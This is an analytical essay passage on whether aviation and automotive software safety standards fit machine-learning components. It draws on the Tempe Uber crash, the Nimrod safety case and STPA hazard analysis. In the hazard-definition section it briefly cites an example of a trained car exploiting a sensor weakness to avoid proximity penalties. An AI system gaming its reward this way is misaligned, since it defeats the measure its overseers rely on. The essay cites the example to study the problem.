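A baseline also needs a record of success, and aviation's is very good. In 2012, Holloway called the evidence for DO-178B's success "quite strong". Investigators had not attributed any fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error, and warning systems that rely heavily on software had nearly eliminated crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) counted over 22,000 certified jets in service and found that no aircraft loss in passenger service had been ascribed to software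 failure.

These statements predate the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after faulty sensor readings. Software can comply with DO-178B while correctly implementing a dangerous requirement, so whether such accidents count against the standard depends on what it is supposed to ensure.

A good safety record does not show that the standard caused it. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, call the argument from history unconvincing, even though Holloway had earlier been impressed by the same record. Careful developers may both comply with the standard and build safe software, so the two could occur together even if compliance had no effect. Accidents are so rare that many systems have too little operating experience to measure their accident rates. Developers have also used several versions of the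 standards, and there are anecdotes about lenient assessors. Daniels quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who thinks DO-178B is probably effective because its rules are sound and people apply them diligently. Rushby also mentions safety culture, experience and conservatism outside the standard.

Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on the question in 2014 and found no widely accepted definition of what it means for a standard to "work". They describe four possibilities:

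- It limits uncertainty about how the software behaves or affects safety.
- It prevents or catches particular mistakes.
- It teaches good practice or keeps incompetent developers out of the field.
- It gives certifiers the power to insist on safer designs.

The value of a gap analysis depends heavily on how the standard works. If it works by catching particular mistakes, the content of each clause matters, and so does any gap in it. If it works mainly by keeping weak companies out or giving the regulator more power, another demanding standard might do almost as well. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software without any standard. That would fit the third possibility, but it was an untested opinion.

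Few studies examine the effect of individual levels or clauses. Daniels knew of no public evidence on the defect rate of Level A software, on differences between the five levels or on whether individual objectives work. He cites a comparison by Andy German, who found no significant difference between Levels A and B in the rate of anomalies that static analysis (examining code without running it) identifies. This result is less damaging than it sounds because Level A's additional requirements concern confidence, and a second check can be worth having even when it only confirms the first. Still, if the additional work regularly found faults, the finished code would probably show some sign of it, unless static analysis can't detect faults of that kind.

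*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers the most precise account of why certification might work, and claims to be the first scientific explanation of how it does so in commercial aviation. Its central quantity is the probability that a piece of software has no faults. Call this p, and let q be the probability that faulty software fails in any one use. If the uses are independent, ordinary probability gives the chance of n uses without a failure:

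P(n) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

If p is 0.99, this chance never falls below 99%, however large n is. High confidence that software is free of faults can therefore justify relying on it for far longer than anyone could test it. To estimate p, the paper suggests asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met all seven objectives in the section of DO-178C on reviewing low-level requirements, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of a flaw in those requirements. Their answers would start to show what a group of clauses contributes, but the paper only proposed collecting them.

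The explanation doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector. Engineers expect a trained detector to give some wrong answers, so p is practically zero and only (1 − q)ⁿ is left. With one error per million images, the chance of getting through a million images without an error is about 37%. A wrong answer on one image need not cause an accident, but the safety argument has to rest on how often errors occur and how the rest of the vehicle handles them. If freedom from faults explains aviation's record, a network could meet every objective in DO-178C without giving us reason to expect a similar record from it.

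The long survival of a clause is weak evidence that it works. The committee that wrote DO-178C had instructions to maintain "backward compatibility with DO-178B", except where this would prevent the standard from adequately addressing current practice, emerging trends or changing technology. The committee updated the older text and put most of its guidance on newer techniques into supplements. Much of the baseline that analysts now apply to neural networks therefore goes back to DO-178B, which dates from 1992. If a clause appears in both versions, experts may have re-examined and approved it, or nobody may have had a strong enough reason to change it.

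### The advice against end-to-end learning

One recommendation in the 2017 analysis of ISO 26262 comes close to openly judging the technology by the standard. Some researchers had trained a single network to produce steering commands directly from raw sensor data, without separate components for detecting lanes or planning a path. Salay and colleagues acknowledged recent successes with this end-to-end approach but recommended that ISO 26262 allow learning only inside individual components. Their reason was that end-to-end learning is incompatible with the standard's assumptions about stable hierarchical architectures.

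As stated, this reasoning is circular. The analysis was meant to find where ISO 26262 fails to fit machine learning, and a failure to fit can't by itself show which of the two should change. Elsewhere in the paper, Salay and colleagues sometimes chose to change the standard. They proposed rewording clauses that were biased towards languages such as C and Java, and relaxing the demand for a complete specification because they found that nobody could completely specify pedestrian recognition. For end-to-end learning, they restricted the technology instead.

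They also objected to end-to-end networks for reasons that don't depend on ISO 26262. Dividing a system into components lets human assessors understand it piece by piece and lets analysts combine proofs about the components into a proof about the whole system. An end-to-end network may develop something like components during training, but slightly different training data can rearrange them arbitrarily, so an assessor can't count on reusing an earlier assessment. In some cases, the end-to-end approach also needs exponentially more training data than a programmed architecture.

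The objection about changing structure could also be made against the pedestrian detector, whose internal structure can change in the same way when engineers retrain it. But the detector keeps a fixed task within the vehicle, so engineers can compare its outputs with labelled images and add a second detector or a programmed rule to catch its mistakes. A network that goes directly from the camera to the steering need not produce any intermediate output to check. If it steers towards a pedestrian, engineers may not be able to tell whether it failed to detect the person or detected the person and still steered wrongly.

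So the advice was a reasonable safety judgement for 2017, but its justification was poor. This matters in practice because the reasons that don't depend on ISO 26262 can weaken as the technology changes, while incompatibility with the standard would remain until somebody rewrote it. Better methods for interpreting networks would help with some of those reasons, and so would a design that reports intermediate results. The same reasons also apply to more than end-to-end systems. Salay and colleagues warn that a single learned component can cause the same problems if it is too complex, so a rule that permits learning in components may allow much of what it was meant to exclude.

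### Reasons to keep the old clauses

Defenders of DO-178C can fairly reply that critics often overstate its rigidity. The standard explicitly lets developers replace the activities it describes with others if the authority approves. For this reason, Holloway and Graydon left nearly all activities out of their reconstruction. The permission helps less with a neural network, however, because it covers only activities, and the objectives still apply. A developer may invent a new way of tracing low-level requirements but still has to trace them, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practically impossible for the weights of a network. At Level C and above, the developer would need to argue that other means meet the objective's purpose, which again requires knowing the purpose.

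A stronger defence is that people who don't know why a rule exists are poorly equipped to judge whether to discard it. Graydon and Holloway warn that a seemingly harmless change in practice could disrupt whatever has been keeping software safe. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, describes how a design's integrity degrades when developers lose track of the reasons for its requirements. She also thinks software engineers still lack a systematic understanding of the relative merits of different approaches to assurance. If so, the lack of evidence for an old clause is not an argument for a new one.

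Shaw gives an example of what can go wrong when people apply rules about software only to code. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file, which caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. The company first explained, in Shaw's paraphrase, that it had validated its last code release in February and had released only data that night. The weights of a neural network are also data, so rules applied only to code would not cover them.

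Some DO-178C objectives, such as controlling which version of the software each aircraft loads, have a clear purpose that doesn't depend on how the software was produced. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a learned component at any level can meet the objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. An analyst who rejected the whole baseline because it was written for programmed software would lose these protections for no good reason.

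### Which criticisms survive

The lack of proof that the standards work doesn't mean that gaps don't matter, so the sweeping version of the criticism fails. An unproven clause may or may not protect people, and some clauses can be justified well enough without accident statistics, such as a requirement that the installed version be the one that was tested.

The criticism is much stronger against verdicts that leave out the purpose of a clause. In *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, Wiels (2014) suggested a thought experiment in which one tries to prove that any software that conforms to a standard is correct, without claiming that anyone could do it. Graydon and Holloway explain that, for such a proof, conformance would have to rule out incorrect software, and each failure to conform would have to correspond to a way in which the software is wrong. Structural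 coverage fails the first condition because it lets a faulty network through, and the rule about variable names fails the second because a network without variable names is no worse for lacking them. A bare verdict of "applies" or "does not apply" is therefore wrong in both cases.

Aviation's safety record is also a poor argument for applying DO-178C to learned components, though it is a good reason for caution about changing how engineers build conventional software. That record comes from programs whose faults developers could find and remove. Even if a gap analysis shows that a network meets the same objectives, it cannot establish that meeting them has the same effect.

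Analysts could answer part of this criticism by adding a column for the warrant next to each verdict. They could already fill it in for configuration management. For structural coverage, they could state the purpose but not the reason for the threshold. For many other objectives, Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction suggests that the entry would have to be "unknown".

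## Hazards that a comparison of clauses does not find

A gap analysis has one row for each clause of a standard, so it has no row for a hazard that no clause mentions. Stating the warrant next to each verdict would improve the analysis of existing clauses, but it would not help with such a hazard.

### Searching in both directions

An analyst who checks whether each clause applies to a learned component will find every clause that has no counterpart in the component, such as the rule about variable names. But this procedure never starts from a hazard, so even a very careful analyst can miss one that no clause addresses. To find such a hazard, the analyst has to list the ways the system could hurt people and look for a clause that deals with each one.

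| Subject | From software clauses to the component | From hazards to software clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | A clause on version control exists and applies. | "The van runs an untested version" leads to the same clause. |
| Variable names | A clause exists, but a network has no variable names to confuse. | No hazard of a network leads to this clause. |
| Coverage of the training data | No clause mentions training data, so the question does not come up. | "The detector misses people in wheelchairs because few appear in the training images" leads to no clause. |
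| Driver complacency | No clause mentions the driver's attention, so the question does not come up. | "The driver stops watching the road because the van usually brakes by itself" leads to no clause. |

Gap analysts add some missing clauses, as Salay and Czarnecki did for data sets, but those clauses don't come from the comparison. Comparing two documents in both directions, as the runway-sign team did, can reveal what is in one but not the other, but it can't reveal a hazard that is missing from both.

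Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, which limits any search that starts from hazards. Such lists can be long, though. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) cites a project that identified 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision algorithms. The paper also points out that the 2017 analysis of ISO 26262 does not consider how effectively the techniques it accepts cover newly identified hazards and failure modes. For example, a tester could thoroughly test the edges of an input range and never show the detector a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun.

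### The definition of a hazard

The first edition of ISO 26262 counts something as a hazard only if it could cause harm through a malfunction of the system under development. This definition is hard to apply to a component that engineers expect to make mistakes. Suppose the van's detector must recognise 98% of pedestrians and does so. When it misses one of the other 2%, it is still meeting its requirement, so it is unclear whether it has malfunctioned.

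Salay and colleagues objected to this definition in their 2017 analysis. Their example is a driver who thinks the automated steering is more capable than it is and stops monitoring it. The standard already requires developers to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues thought this might be too simple a view of the problem. As automation takes over more of the driving, drivers can lose the skill to step in, so harm may occur without a malfunction or misuse. They recommended widening the definition to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle.

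This counts in favour of gap analysis, since a definition is part of the text an analyst can examine. But the analysts could tell that this definition was too narrow because they knew the research on how people behave around automation. An analyst who knew only ISO 26262 and neural networks would have had little reason to object to it.

Salay and colleagues also describe hazards that they think the existing definition can handle. For example, a car trained with penalties for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is. They trace this to a fault in the reward function, the rule that scores the car's behaviour during training, and conclude that it fits the standard's guidelines. That is reasonable once somebody has recognised that the reward function is faulty. Until then, the car is doing what its training rewarded,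 and an analyst looking for malfunctions may not find one.

The car industry has a second standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs without a malfunction. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers the limitations of sensors and algorithms and foreseeable misuse. According to Radlak and colleagues, its first version, ISO/PAS 21448, applied to the two lowest levels of driving automation, and a third standard covers deliberate attacks. A guide from the German automotive industry association (VDA, 2025) lists hazard analysis and risk assessment, SOTIF and STPA (described below) as separate methods of risk analysis.

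Adding ISO 21448 did not entirely close the gap for learned components. Salay and Czarnecki examined the standard while it was still in development and found that it addressed performance limitations in hazard analysis and vehicle testing, but not in software development. Part 6 of ISO 26262 had detailed requirements for developing software but considered only malfunctions. Neither standard therefore covered a pedestrian detector's blind spots during software development, and a clause-by-clause analysis of either one would have covered only half of the problem.

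### Whether every fault ends as a wrong output

ISO 26262 requires developers to work out how faults could lead to harm, using methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the effects of each failure. Salay and colleagues asked whether a learned component needs a different analysis. They agreed that it can have unusual faults, for example in its training set or learning algorithm. But they argued that these faults can only increase the component's error rate, and that every error is an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of programmed software take the same form. They concluded that failure analysis is no different for a learned component and that the existing recommendations apply.

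The argument is correct, but "an incorrect output" is such a broad category that it leaves out much of what determines whether anyone gets hurt, including whether errors occur together. Suppose the van's camera takes ten images of each pedestrian as the van approaches, and the van brakes if the detector recognises the person in any of them. Two detectors make the same kind of error equally often, each missing the pedestrian in 1% of images. The first misses images at random, so its chance of missing the same person in all ten is one in 10²⁰. The second misses every image of people with umbrellas, who make up 1% of pedestrians, and recognises everybody else, so the van will fail to brake for one pedestrian in a hundred.

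A comparison of clauses also misses drift in the conditions of use. If electric scooters become common after the detector is trained, an FMEA that starts from faults in parts can easily overlook the resulting errors, because no part has broken.

The conclusion also leaves out the detector's effect on the driver. If the software wrongly fails to brake for a share e of pedestrians, and the driver also fails to brake in a share d of those cases, the van fails to brake for a share e × d. With e at 1 in 100 and an alert driver for whom d is 1 in 50, the van fails to brake for one pedestrian in 5,000. Suppose engineers then reduce e to 1 in 1,000, but the driver comes to trust the van so much that d rises to 1 in 2. The van now fails to brake for one pedestrian in 2,000, so it is more dangerous even though the detector is ten times better. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is well documented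 in other kinds of automation.

Salay and colleagues were aware of much of this. In the same paper, they discuss complacent drivers, recommend redundant detectors with different training sets, and warn that a measured error rate may differ from the rate in service. The problem is their conclusion, which can lead a reader to carry out the old failure analysis unchanged.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes FMEA more broadly because it was designed for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software failures come from the design. FMEA also concentrates on failures of parts, so it does not account for failures that emerge only in the whole system. Khlaaf says that FMEA still belongs inside a wider risk assessment, but that other methods, including STPA, are needed for complex interactions between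 subsystems.

### How STPA searches for hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm to be prevented. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, summarises the theory behind it as the view that inadequate control causes accidents. An analyst therefore looks for ways in which control could be inadequate, whether or not a part has failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, wrote a practical guide for people using the method on real systems, and researchers have since tried it on frontier AI too. It has four steps, which the van can illustrate:

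1. The analyst states the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the van, one loss is an injured pedestrian, and one hazard is that the van gets too close to a person to stop in time.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what information comes back. The braking software controls the brakes and gets information about the road from the detector. The driver can also brake and is supposed to supervise the software, while the company trains and supervises the driver.
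3. The analyst takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe to omit it, to provide it, to provide it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Omitting to brake is unsafe when a person is in the van's path. Braking hard can be unsafe on an empty road with a lorry close behind.
4. The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. The software might not brake because the detector failed to recognise a person in a wheelchair, or because its designers told it to ignore brief detections. The driver might not brake because the software had always done so before.

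Driver complacency is one of the ordinary answers in the fourth step, because the diagram includes the driver as a controller alongside the software. The analyst can find it without a clause about drivers.

STPA still depends on the analyst's knowledge. An analyst who leaves the company out of the control structure will probably not ask how it supervises its drivers. In the fourth step, the analyst can raise the possibility that the training images were unsuitable, but only somebody who knows the data can say which people are missing from them.

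### Comparisons of STPA with older methods

Much of the evidence in STPA's favour comes from the people who developed it. Leveson (2003) compared an STPA with a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and found the STPA more complete. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) likewise argues that fault trees overlook important causes of accidents, such as flawed requirements.

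STPA's developers also criticised ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guide to assessing the safety of aircraft systems. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) apply STPA to the guide's own worked example, an aircraft wheel brake. They argue that the guide's process has limited effectiveness for modern complex systems, where harmful interactions and flawed requirements have become harder to recognise.

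In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2014) accepted that redoing a worked example is a standard method of comparison and that engineers have to do better than the traditional methods. But he was wary of generalising too far from the result. His caution is reasonable, because an example in a guide is meant to teach a procedure and may be less thorough than an analysis for a real aircraft. The team that redoes the example can also see the first team's work.

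Other comparisons gave mixed results. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which considers how each function of a system could fail, and preferred STPA. *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA* examined a car system that warns of and prevents forward collisions, and found STPA effective and efficient for a moderate amount of effort. But when researchers later applied FMEA to the same system, the two methods gave similar results. Since this system is similar to the van's automatic braking, that result is a reason not to assume that STPA will always find what FMEA misses.

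A controlled experiment can remove some of these problems. In one, 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, aircraft collision avoidance and anti-lock brakes, and the researchers compared the software safety requirements each method produced. The students had no stake in STPA's success, but they were not experienced safety engineers, and nobody had a complete list of the requirements they should have found.

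Without such a list, a count of hazards shows little about how complete an analysis is. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and a second team, working independently, finds 30. If 20 are on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 60 in total, and the first team found two thirds of them. If only five are on both lists, the same reasoning gives a total of about 240, and the first team's 40 hazards are only one sixth of them. This estimate assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, so it will be too low if there are some that neither team would think of. Counts also depend on whether an analyst treats "misses pedestrians in rain" and "misses pedestrians in snow" as one hazard or two.

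An accident gives researchers at least one hazard that certainly belonged on the list.

### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

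The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then reclassified her several times as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

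The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such situations, because the company was worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. The operator was supposed to take over in this time, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

By the end of that second, even the hardest braking Uber's design allowed could not have prevented the collision. The design did not permit hard braking merely to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

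The car's automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The misclassifications were wrong outputs, as the 2017 analysis would have predicted, but NTSB investigators regarded such errors as normal in a system under development. They asked why nothing else had prevented the collision. Their report gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, operator oversight and measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

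The following table shows whether Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, would have raised each of the main factors from the report. The answers are judgements about the standard, not findings of the investigation.

| Factor | Would a software clause have raised it? |
|---|---|
| The design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. | Only if the hazard analysis had already produced a requirement about them. |
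| The software discarded an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. | Possibly, through a design review or a test of path prediction. |
| The software held back braking for a second and did not brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. | Probably not. Tests against the specification would have confirmed both. |
| Uber switched off the car's original emergency braking system. | Possibly. Recommendations on redundancy could have prompted the question. |
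| Uber replaced two operators with one and rarely checked the videos of them at work. | No. |
| The operator was looking at her phone. | No, although hazard analysis under Part 3 should consider foreseeable misuse. |
| Uber's safety culture was inadequate. | No, although Part 2, on safety management, requires a safety culture. |
| Arizona did not oversee the tests sufficiently. | No. |

Software clauses could have helped with some of these factors, especially the lost tracking history, but many of the others concern people and organisations, or design decisions that the software carried out correctly. A gap analysis can also leave out relevant requirements when it selects which areas to examine. Part 2 requires a safety culture, which is just as necessary with a programmed component as with a learned one. Salay and colleagues therefore did not select Part 2 and gave no verdict on it, even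 though the lack of a good safety culture contributed to this death.

Uber knew about the relevant hazards. It trained operators to prepare for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians during tests. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Yet the software's design did not account for these pedestrians, and it relied on the operator to handle emergencies. In late 2017, Uber also removed the second operator, who might have noticed that the first was not watching the road.

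The decision to disable the car's original emergency braking system shows how two parts that both work can create a hazard together. The radar in Volvo's built-in system operated on the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising one system's commands over the other's. Uber and Volvo therefore had Volvo's system switch off whenever Uber's was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its system active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome, but a British research organisation's track test also found that the system could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the speed of impact.

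A search that started from hazards could have connected these facts. The control structure would have shown that the software relied on the operator during the one-second delay but did not alert her when the delay began. It would also have raised the question of how well one person could stay alert in a car that usually drove itself. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. According to the NTSB report, research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they do even worse when the system rarely fails.

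An analyst in 2017 would have had to pick out the same combination from many others without knowing which would lead to an accident, and Uber would have had to act on the finding. The important hazards in the collision lay largely outside the software clauses, but this one case can't show how often an STPA would have found them in time.

### Software that did what its specification required

Accidents of this kind also happen without machine learning. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 whose software prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. Its criteria for detecting a landing included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. On one unusual landing, the software did not deploy the thrust reversers until nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override it.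 The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire.

The flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, also did what Boeing had specified when it pushed the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the pilots did not regain control after that sensor gave false readings. In both cases, an assessor who compared the software with its requirements could have found full compliance, because the mistakes were in the assumptions behind the requirements about the landing, the sensor or the pilots.

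### Leaving hazards to a separate process

Defenders of software standards can reply that hazards should be found outside the software process. DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to find them, and ISO 26262 places the hazard analysis before software development. A gap analysis of the software clauses therefore does not need to find the hazards again.

This describes the standards correctly. It is also a fair answer to the complaint that DO-178C has no objective about inattentive pilots. The 737 MAX doesn't refute it, because the system process there produced a dangerous requirement, and the remedy is to improve that process.

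The division works only if the system engineers can write a requirement such that any component that meets it will be safe enough in the system. Then the system engineers don't need to know how the component works inside, and the software engineers don't need to know about every hazard. The speed limiter satisfies this condition. If two limiters request zero torque exactly when the rule requires it, the system engineers can use either one without repeating their hazard analysis.

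A pedestrian detector might be required to recognise 98% of the pedestrians in a set of test images. One detector could miss pedestrians at random, while another's misses include everyone in a wheelchair. Both meet the requirement, but they create different hazards. The system engineers can't complete their hazard analysis until the detector has been trained and they know how it fails. If the software engineers retrain it, the pattern of misses may change while the score stays at 98%, which would make the hazard analysis out of date.

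Engineers can reduce this dependence by specifying more. They could limit how many consecutive images the detector may miss the same person in, or set a separate minimum for people in wheelchairs. Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications, such as a maximum height for pedestrians, and a "safety envelope" that lets a learned component choose only among behaviours known to be safe. These measures bring the detector closer to the condition that the speed limiter satisfies, but only for the kinds of error that somebody has anticipated.

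Rules for the whole vehicle can be more exact. In Khlaaf's example, an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can test a car against this number. But the car can obey the rule only if it detects other road users and predicts their movements, tasks that nobody can fully specify. Uber's limit on automatic braking, 7 metres per second squared, was just as exact, but it did not help the car recognise a woman with a bicycle.

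The separate process therefore suits a component such as the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu, for which engineers can say what a correct answer is. For a pedestrian detector, the hazard analysts and the people who train the network have to keep exchanging information. To make this easier, Radlak and colleagues propose starting the machine learning work in Part 3 of ISO 26262, where developers define the system and analyse its hazards, and continuing it after release with monitoring under Part 7. A gap analysis restricted to Part 6 starts after the hazard analysis and ends before the vehicle goes into service, so it has no place to record that the detector's errors have created a new hazard.

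## Whether the method encourages checklist compliance

Critics also say that a table of verdicts encourages people to tick off clauses instead of making a system safe. They argue that developers may satisfy the wording of a clause without serving its purpose, that assessors may count closed gaps instead of judging risk, and that a finished table may give people more confidence than the evidence supports. Any one of these problems can occur without the others. For example, a conscientious developer may have a hurried assessor, or a careful assessor may report to a manager who reads only the total.

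### Satisfying the wording

Suppose the delivery van's engineers have to meet Salay and Czarnecki's new clause on considering a programmed component before using a learned one. They could build a prototype obstacle detector with radar and compare it with the pedestrian detector, or they could write half a page explaining that nobody can define a pedestrian in code. Either would close the gap, but the prototype would take months, and the table would record both the same way.

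An experiment could show whether clauses given without explanation encourage checklist compliance. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of training images, such as wrong labels on people with umbrellas, and ask several teams to comply with a clause on reviewing the data. Half the teams would get only the clause, and the rest would also get an explanation of what the review should catch. If every team marked the clause as complete but the teams without the explanation found fewer faults, that would be good evidence for the claim.

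### Counting closed gaps

An assessor with a week to review 200 rows can easily count the closed ones but cannot easily add up the risks in the others. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, identify part of the reason. Safety standards for industrial machinery list the measures a developer should take at each integrity level but give no way to quantify how well those measures work on software. The numerical targets in the standards apply only to random hardware faults.

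This matters more for learned components. At SIL 4, the strictest level, a safety function should fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. According to Adler and Klaes, trained models for common classification tasks generally get between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases wrong, even after developers have taken many of the usual measures. If a committee wrote a new table of measures for machine learning, a developer could complete every row for SIL 4 and still have a component far less reliable than people expect at that level.

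Assessors may also have a personal reason to count closed clauses instead of judging how much the open ones matter. After an accident, it is easier to defend approving a complete table than making a judgement that turned out to be wrong. Researchers could test whether assessors do count by giving them two files on similar detectors. In the first, the developer has closed 95 of 100 clauses, but one of the open clauses concerns the detector's failure to recognise people in wheelchairs. In the second, the developer has closed only 80, but the 20 open clauses concern matters such as file naming. Assessors who preferred the first file would be relying on the number of closed clauses.

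### Confidence from a finished table

Once every row of a gap analysis table is filled in, the work looks finished. Adler and Klaes point out that an auditor can check every document a standard requires while the argument that these documents demonstrate safety stays implicit. That may do little harm while new systems resemble the ones the standard's writers had in mind. But if the standard assumes, for instance, that safety functions are fairly simple, and that stops being true, the completed table looks the same as before. Graydon and Holloway add that a standard could address every known condition for safety and still fail, because its requirements are too weak or because nobody has recognised an important condition.

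The manufacturer wants to sell the van and the customer wants to drive it, so both benefit from treating the safety question as settled once the last row is filled in. But a table full of good evidence ought to make people more confident, so to support the claim, researchers would have to show that the confidence is excessive. They could ask engineers to estimate the detector's error rate before and after reading the completed table, then compare both estimates with the measured rate. Another sign of excessive confidence would be if teams with a finished table cancelled tests that other teams went on to run.

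A military aircraft accident and a law on hiring software provide some evidence, though neither case involves a gap analysis of a learned component.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent report by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated the wider causes.

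Since 2002, regulations had required a safety case for military aircraft, so that engineers would identify, assess and reduce hazards before they caused an accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise.

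The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was listed as Hazard H73. BAE Systems had left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards on the list, 40% were open and 30% were unclassified. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and did not disclose how much it had left undone. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without having read any of the company's reports. The ministry's team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

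This is strong evidence that people can comply with a requirement without fulfilling its purpose. The regulations called for a search for hazards, but the organisations produced a document instead.

The case gives less support to the claim about counting, because just counting the open hazards would have shown a reader that the work was unfinished. But the review also found a wider problem with military safety cases. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that auditors tended to look at the process instead of the substance. A former railway inspector had given similar evidence to Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself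 was adequate.

People already believed the Nimrod was safe, which helps to explain why they did the work so badly. The document then seems to have strengthened that belief. The review concluded that the handover lulled the ministry's team and QinetiQ into a false sense of security, and Haddon-Cave later called such safety cases "positively dangerous" for this reason.

One accident can't show how often safety cases go wrong, and Haddon-Cave lists a dozen general shortcomings but doesn't say how many safety cases had each one. The review found that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss, but that is a judgement made with hindsight, and the loss followed 30 years of design flaws, fuel leaks and, more recently, budget cuts. Still, the review names specific documents, meetings and decisions, so its account of how the paperwork failed is much more convincing than a general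 complaint about bureaucracy.

The Nimrod case is awkward for critics who want to replace clause lists with safety cases, since the document that failed was a safety case. The argument in a safety case can go wrong, as well as the hazard log, which a critic might dismiss as just another list of items with statuses. Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about diagrams that claim developers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and then refer the reader to the hazard log. These diagrams look like arguments but leave all the difficult reasoning to the log, where the reader may find that matters are less straightforward. Kelly also describes the "apologetic" safety case, which explains why a known weakness doesn't matter so that nobody has to redesign the product.

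Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. According to Defence Equipment & Support, one of the review's most significant results was the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. These remedies concern who writes and challenges the document at least as much as its format.

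### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 took effect in New York City in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The employer can comply even if the audit shows a large disparity.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on the first five months. Acting as job seekers, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

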